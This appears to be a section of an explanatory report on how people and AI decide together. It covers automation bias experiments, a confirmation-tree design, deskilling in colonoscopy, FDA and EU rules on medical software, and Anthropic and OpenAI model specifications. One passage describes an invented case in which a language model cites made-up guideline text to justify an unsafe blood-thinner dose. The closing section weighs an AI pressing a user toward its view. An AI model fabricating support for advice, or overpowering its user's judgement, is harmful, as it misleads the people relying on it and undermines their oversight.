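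They found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but missed much of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from hearing their views. The lack of complementarity there is therefore poor evidence that people use AI badly. The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because chance results can look like real patterns, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

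### Deciding before seeing the AI

The engineer can't correct the AI's opinion with her own if she formed hers by reading the AI's report. One precaution is to make her decide before she reads it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient:

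| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs together cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they didn't make people more accurate overall. By a rough calculation from the table, people using these designs picked the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% when they saw its advice immediately. Rejecting more good advice seems to have offset the gain from rejecting more bad advice.

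Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the study doesn't show what deciding first achieves on its own. The more people liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a bad way to choose between designs. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

These designs don't always work, even when the AI's advice is bad. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations.

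### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Someone who answers before seeing the AI's advice still has to choose whether to switch to the AI's answer. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this choice by having a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

Suppose both engineers are right about 80% of bridges, the AI is right about 85%, and all their errors are independent:

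- The first engineer and the AI are both right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of bridges.
- They disagree on 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 29%.
- The second engineer settles 80% of those disagreements correctly.

The tree's accuracy is 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 91.2%, and it needs an average of 1.29 people per bridge. A majority vote among three such engineers would be right 89.6% of the time. That vote would take an average of 2.32 people per bridge, even if the third voted only when the first two disagreed.

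A person and an AI gain less from working together when they make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the first engineer and the AI both misjudge 3% of bridges, and nobody catches those mistakes because the two agree. If blurred photographs mislead them both, that share could rise to 10%, even though each is as accurate overall as before. The second engineer may also struggle with the same bridges as the first.

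| Errors | First engineer and AI both right | They disagree | Second engineer right when they disagree | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 68% | 29% | 80% | 91.2% |
| First engineer and AI share errors | 75% | 15% | 80% | 87% |
| Engineers also share errors | 75% | 15% | 60% | 84% |

The tree beats the AI alone only if the second engineer is right more often than the AI on the bridges where the AI and the first engineer disagree. In the last two rows, the AI is right on 10 of every 15 such bridges, or 67%. In the last row, the second engineer is right on 60% of them, so the tree is worse than the AI alone.

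Real data look more like the last row. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated the method by combining answers that people and AIs had already given separately. Their six datasets covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether defendants would be arrested again. On all six, the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone beat the tree.

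*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who hadn't seen the advice agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong. Advised people then kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

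Deciding first may make people too reluctant to drop their answer. The comparison somewhat favors the tree, though, because the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and two people who had both seen the AI's advice might also have done better than one.

An organisation can save its best people for the disagreements. It can also adjust the tree to reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the bridge authority set the AI to report a fault even when one was fairly unlikely, a bridge it flagged would stay open only if both engineers independently judged it sound. That makes sense when missing a fault is five times as bad as closing a sound bridge.

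### Trials with doctors

Most of these experiments used members of the public, and AI might help professionals either more or less than it helped them. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. But trials with doctors have had mixed results.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials of GPT-4, now an old model. In one, by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written descriptions. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources and 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained little from a system that did much better than they did.

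In the other trial, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, and the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

An AI's exam results can't settle whether it will help doctors. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or beat trained physicians on kidney-medicine board exams, but that research has relied too much on multiple-choice questions. It reports limited and mixed evidence that AI makes doctors' diagnoses more accurate in realistic settings.

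Changing how specialists work with an AI can help them even when explaining its advice doesn't. *Beyond AI advice* included data from dermatologists looking for skin cancer. Explaining the AI's advice made them no more accurate than the advice alone, but the confirmation tree was about three points better. Breast screening might be a good place to try the tree, since European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Instead, one radiologist and an AI could each read it, and a second radiologist could decide when they disagree.

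### Loss of skill

Working with AI may make people worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

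That drop is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, so some of it could be due to differences in the patients or the time of year rather than lost skill. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

If the effect is real, it would matter even where the AI is always available. Suppose both engineers in the confirmation tree lost skill and each one's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. With independent errors, the tree's accuracy would fall from 91.2% to 84.7%, just below the AI's 85%. The authority would be paying for people who no longer improved its decisions, and they would be less able to take over if the AI failed.

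Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution against losing skills. The confirmation tree includes some of this practice, because people always answer without the AI's advice. This might preserve their skills, but the studies of the tree couldn't test that because they reused old answers.

### Should the person step aside?

If an AI is more accurate alone than with a person, it seems better to leave the person out. Fok and Weld say this may apply to experiments in which explanations helped people only when the AI was far better than they were. The explanations may simply have persuaded people to trust the AI blindly, and Fok and Weld think it naive to call that meaningful oversight.

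For many routine decisions, the objection is right. If an AI is right about 95% of bridges and an engineer using it is right about 92%, her involvement causes 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 bridges. Having her approve all of the AI's answers would avoid those mistakes, but it would waste her time and mislead the public into thinking someone was checking.

But experiments can make people look less useful than they are. In the diagnosis trial, someone had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to notice for herself. The engineer may have heard a new noise that no sensor recorded as she drove over the joint. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites a theory that people and AI are most likely to decide better together than either would alone when good decisions need both digital data and experience that only people have.

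Average accuracy can hide the cases where people are better. In the DeepMind study, sending people the sentences the AI was least sure about raised accuracy to 91.3%. Average accuracy also gives a missed fault the same weight as a needless closure.

If people left individual verdicts to the AI, they could still decide how bad each kind of mistake is, inspect a random sample of the bridges the AI has cleared, and judge the cases where it is unsure. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, Fok and Weld accept that matching the AI's accuracy may be a reasonable goal.

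The authority should find out what the engineer adds before it takes her out of the decision. Before she opens the AI's report, she could record whether she would close the bridge, and the authority could call a second engineer if she and the AI disagree. At the accuracies in the first example, it would call one on about three nights in ten. After enough nights, and enough inspections to show who was right, the authority would know whether the calls were worth making.

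## Rules that ask for support people can check

The road authority can decide how its own engineers work with AI. Regulators can make checkable support a condition of selling a system, or they can reward developers who provide it, as US law on medical software does.

### The US exemption for medical software

In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software has to meet all four criteria in the statute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January. The table applies them to the engineer's AI report as if the bridge were a patient.

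| To be exempt, the software must | Would the bridge report qualify? |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | No. It analyses photographs and strain readings. |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Only in part. The maintenance records would count. |
| Support a health professional's decision or give recommendations about it | Doubtful. The FDA accepts some long-term risk estimates, but not one for the next 24 hours. |
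| Enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Probably not, because she has to decide tonight. |

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but the FDA oversees it and may require clearance or approval first. Developers can therefore avoid a lot of work by making their software's advice checkable.

The rules don't always favour the software that is easiest to check. Software that circles a fracture on an X-ray counts as a medical device because it analyses an image, even though a doctor could look at the circled bone and see whether it is broken.

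### What a doctor should be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- how the developer built and tested it, in plain language, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- the facts about the particular patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

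Developers can take a different approach if it also lets a professional review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also warns against information overload, and recommends putting the details that matter most to the decision first and making the rest available.

Two of the FDA's examples are nearly the same except for what the doctor can check. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program identifies the studies that best match the patient, gives the full reports and summarises how strong each study is. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best matches. The FDA would regulate only the depression program as a device.

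Most of the recommended disclosures are the same for every patient. They help a doctor judge how reliable the software is, but only facts about the patient help the doctor check a particular recommendation. An invented case in Xu (2026), *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, shows how much those facts can matter. A language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for a patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information calls for half that dose if at least two of three conditions are met: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets all three, but the model cites made-up guideline text to justify the full dose. A busy doctor approves the full dose, and the patient bleeds severely.

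If the software had shown the patient's three figures beside the three limits, the doctor could have caught the error in seconds. The ranking of cancer drugs is much harder to check. Given enough time, a doctor could read the studies but might still not know whether the program had ranked the drugs correctly. In its example, the FDA assumes that the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies.

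The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need to test usability. A stricter rule would require developers to give doctors some wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors rejected. In the experiments described earlier, people often missed errors even when they had all the information they needed to catch them, so a list of disclosures is weak evidence that doctors will catch errors.

### Can a language model meet the test?

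Xu argues that language models fail the fourth criterion in three ways. Nobody can inspect the calculations behind an answer, and an explanation the model writes afterwards is just more output. The model's citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The model also usually gives one confident recommendation without showing how uncertain that recommendation is.

The point about hidden calculations seems the weakest, because a doctor who can compare a dose with the prescribing information doesn't need to know how the model arrived at it. The problem with citations is more serious, since a doctor who has to open every source may save no time by using the model. Designers can reduce that work by showing the supporting passage, but many recommendations depend on more than one passage.

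The FDA's guidance mentions AI only as one method a developer might describe. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a nearly identical version from 6 January, notes that the guidance doesn't explain how chatbots for doctors could meet the criteria.

### One recommendation or several

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, so developers had to offer a list of options even when only one made sense. The FDA still doesn't think a single recommendation meets the third criterion. But it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

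This change is sensible because adding unsuitable drugs to a list would only give the doctor more to read. But Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The software could also wrongly decide that only one option is appropriate. A doctor who sees one antibiotic can't tell whether the software considered the others and rejected them for good reasons. A short note on why the software rejected the next-best drug might help doctors catch such mistakes, much as evidence for every price helped people in the house-price experiment.

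### Urgent decisions

In the FDA's view, software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, even if the developer explains the alarm well.

The experiments on urgent decisions partly support this view, but people in a hurry did even worse without AI, so banning software for urgent decisions could do harm. The FDA's approach is better than a ban because the developer and the regulator can do some of the checking months before the emergency.

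It is less clear which decisions count as urgent. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can go unregulated, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA doesn't say where it draws the line between these two cases. An article in the National Law Review also raises the question of how much of health care the FDA might consider time-critical.

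### Too much disclosure or too little?

Developers' lawyers have mostly complained about having to disclose too much. Gonzalez and Newberger write that the 2022 requirements seemed almost impossible to meet, especially for companies that wanted to keep their methods secret. They welcome the 2026 version because it allows more general descriptions, but they also ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patients' safety, and note that it made the changes without seeking public comment. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, had earlier argued that the agency's approach to AI in medical records software could conflict with the purpose of the law (Craven, 2025).

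Clinical researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that making an AI's output explainable isn't enough, because nobody knows how much to show doctors, when to show it or how to lay it out. For example, the software could list every possible diagnosis, or only the most likely ones until the doctor has ruled them out. A short list might omit the right diagnosis, but a long one could make it easy to miss or lead to unnecessary tests. The FDA's advice to avoid overload is reasonable, but it leaves these questions to developers.

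The FDA also doesn't review whether exempt software works. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that much of the AI now entering hospitals falls outside the agency's oversight. The paper opposes removing a separate federal rule that made developers publish a schedule for validating and updating their software. A doctor who is the only safeguard needs to know when someone last tested the software.

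Medical groups also want to change who is liable for mistakes. In October 2026, provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The following month, the American Medical Association decided to seek laws protecting doctors who reject an AI's advice, and to support making vendors liable for defective products (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Legal protection would help, because a doctor who could be sued for overruling an AI has a reason to follow it even when the evidence points the other way. But moving all the liability to vendors could give doctors less reason to check the AI's advice.

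The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI devices, which would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on this approach. The FDA suggests that there may be no sharp line between informing people and directing them, and that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on. It also raises the concern that patients may be less able than professionals to judge an answer's reliability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports rating risk this way but wants exempt software to stay exempt.

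### The EU's AI Act

The EU regulates medical software even when it is easy to check. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that software which informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a regulated device by default, and that the rules are stricter if an error could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some systems used in hiring, lending and policing. The bridge system might also count as high-risk, because the Act covers safety components used in managing road traffic.

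Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developers' instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it.

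Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is more like the confirmation tree, although the Act doesn't require either person to decide before seeing the AI's answer.

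*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies a related weakness in the device rules, which classify software by its intended purpose, such as informing or driving a decision, even though its influence depends on how people use it. Xu imagines a clinic whose staff accept 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings for suicide. The chatbot might be labelled as support for a clinician's judgement, but in practice it would be making nearly all of those decisions. Regulators could detect this by requiring clinics to record how often staff overrule the software and how often they are right to do so.

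The Act was originally to apply these requirements from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council backed the later dates in 2026.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

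Regulators mostly set requirements for a system's design, testing and instructions. AI developers also publish documents on how they want their models to behave in conversation, and these cover some of the ways true statements can mislead.

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes, with neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should never create a false impression, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It may change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, so that people can reach their own conclusions.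 Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 edition told models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others. It also ranked the possible results of answering a question, from best to worst:

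1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A model that hedges every answer does badly under this ranking, because it loses the benefit of being confident when it is right. To do well, a model must distinguish answers that are likely to be wrong from those that are likely to be right, so OpenAI is asking for discrimination as well as calibration.

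In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes faithfulness as the foundation and instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

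OpenAI and Anthropic give different reasons for leaving decisions to people. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command, from OpenAI to developers to users, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought were good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. Anthropic relies more on Claude's own judgement and honesty, within limits that put human oversight first.

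This might matter if a company's instructions conflict with a user's need for balanced information, but it would rarely matter to the engineer. If she asked only whether to close the bridge, both companies would presumably want their models to answer directly, say how sure they were, and mention anything that might change her mind.

There is little direct evidence on how well the models comply, and it looks mixed. In the chart-reading quiz described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was about right and Claude Fable 5's was too low, but a related OpenAI model was far too confident about open problems in geometry. Researchers designed these experiments for other purposes, and a model can do well in one and badly in another. OpenAI also notes that the Model Spec includes commitments about the company's intentions in training, which nobody can test just by questioning a model.

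### When the AI is right but can't show why

Suppose the AI has compared tonight's strain readings with those from thousands of other joints. It concludes with 90% confidence that this joint is failing, and it is right. But its estimate depends on hundreds of tiny differences between readings, and the engineer can see only one high reading and some photographs of steel that looks sound. Should the AI press her to close the bridge, or lay out the evidence and leave the choice to her?

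If the AI were medical software that the FDA regulated as a device, she would rely partly on tests done before tonight. Under the EU's rules, she would need to know the system's limits and be able to overrule it, but she wouldn't need to understand its reasons for every warning. Anthropic and OpenAI would want the AI to report its 90% figure and admit that it has no simple explanation for it. It must not invent a crack in a photograph, even to prevent a collapse. It could object if she decided to leave the bridge open, but she would still make the decision.

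There is a good case for the AI pressing her to close the bridge. At a 90% chance of a fault, the expected loss is 90 units if the bridge stays open and two if it closes. If the AI showed her the reading and the photographs without its estimate, she would probably leave the bridge open. That would respect her judgement in one sense, but withhold the most useful information the AI has. As Hardwig argued, people often sensibly rely on experts whose reasons they can't follow, and an expert this worried would be unlikely to raise the concern only once.

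The objection is that an AI that was sure but wrong would press her just as hard. In the example, the AI is right, but neither she nor the AI knows that. Its developers have to choose how it behaves on every night when it is sure, including the nights when it is wrong.

Suppose that when the AI presses her, she follows 95% of its advice, right or wrong. When it states its confidence and lays out the evidence, she follows 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. These rates are invented, but they give the following average losses:

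| The AI's advice | The AI presses her | The AI lays out the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Close, and the bridge is faulty | 5 units | 20 units |
| Close, but the bridge is sound | 19 units | 8 units |
| Leave open, and the bridge is sound | 1 unit | 4 units |
| Leave open, but the bridge is faulty | 95 units | 40 units |

With these figures, pressing her to close the bridge is better if that advice is right more than about 42% of the time, but pressing her to leave it open is better only if that advice is right about 95% of the time. An AI should therefore be much more willing to insist on a warning than on a reassurance, at least when missing a fault is so much worse than closing a bridge needlessly.

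This calculation probably overstates the benefit of pressing, even for warnings. After a few needless closures, she would no longer follow 95% of the AI's advice. Pressing also discourages her from using information the AI lacks, such as the fact that contractors moved gauge 7 this afternoon. And training an AI to be insistent may also train it to be convincing, which would make its mistakes harder for her to notice.

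The AI can also insist on claims she can check. It could link to reports showing that workers opened 20 joints after similar warnings and found faults in 18. Or it could predict that the bearing under gauge 7 has shifted by a few millimetres, and urge her to stop the traffic while someone goes down with a torch and a ruler to check.
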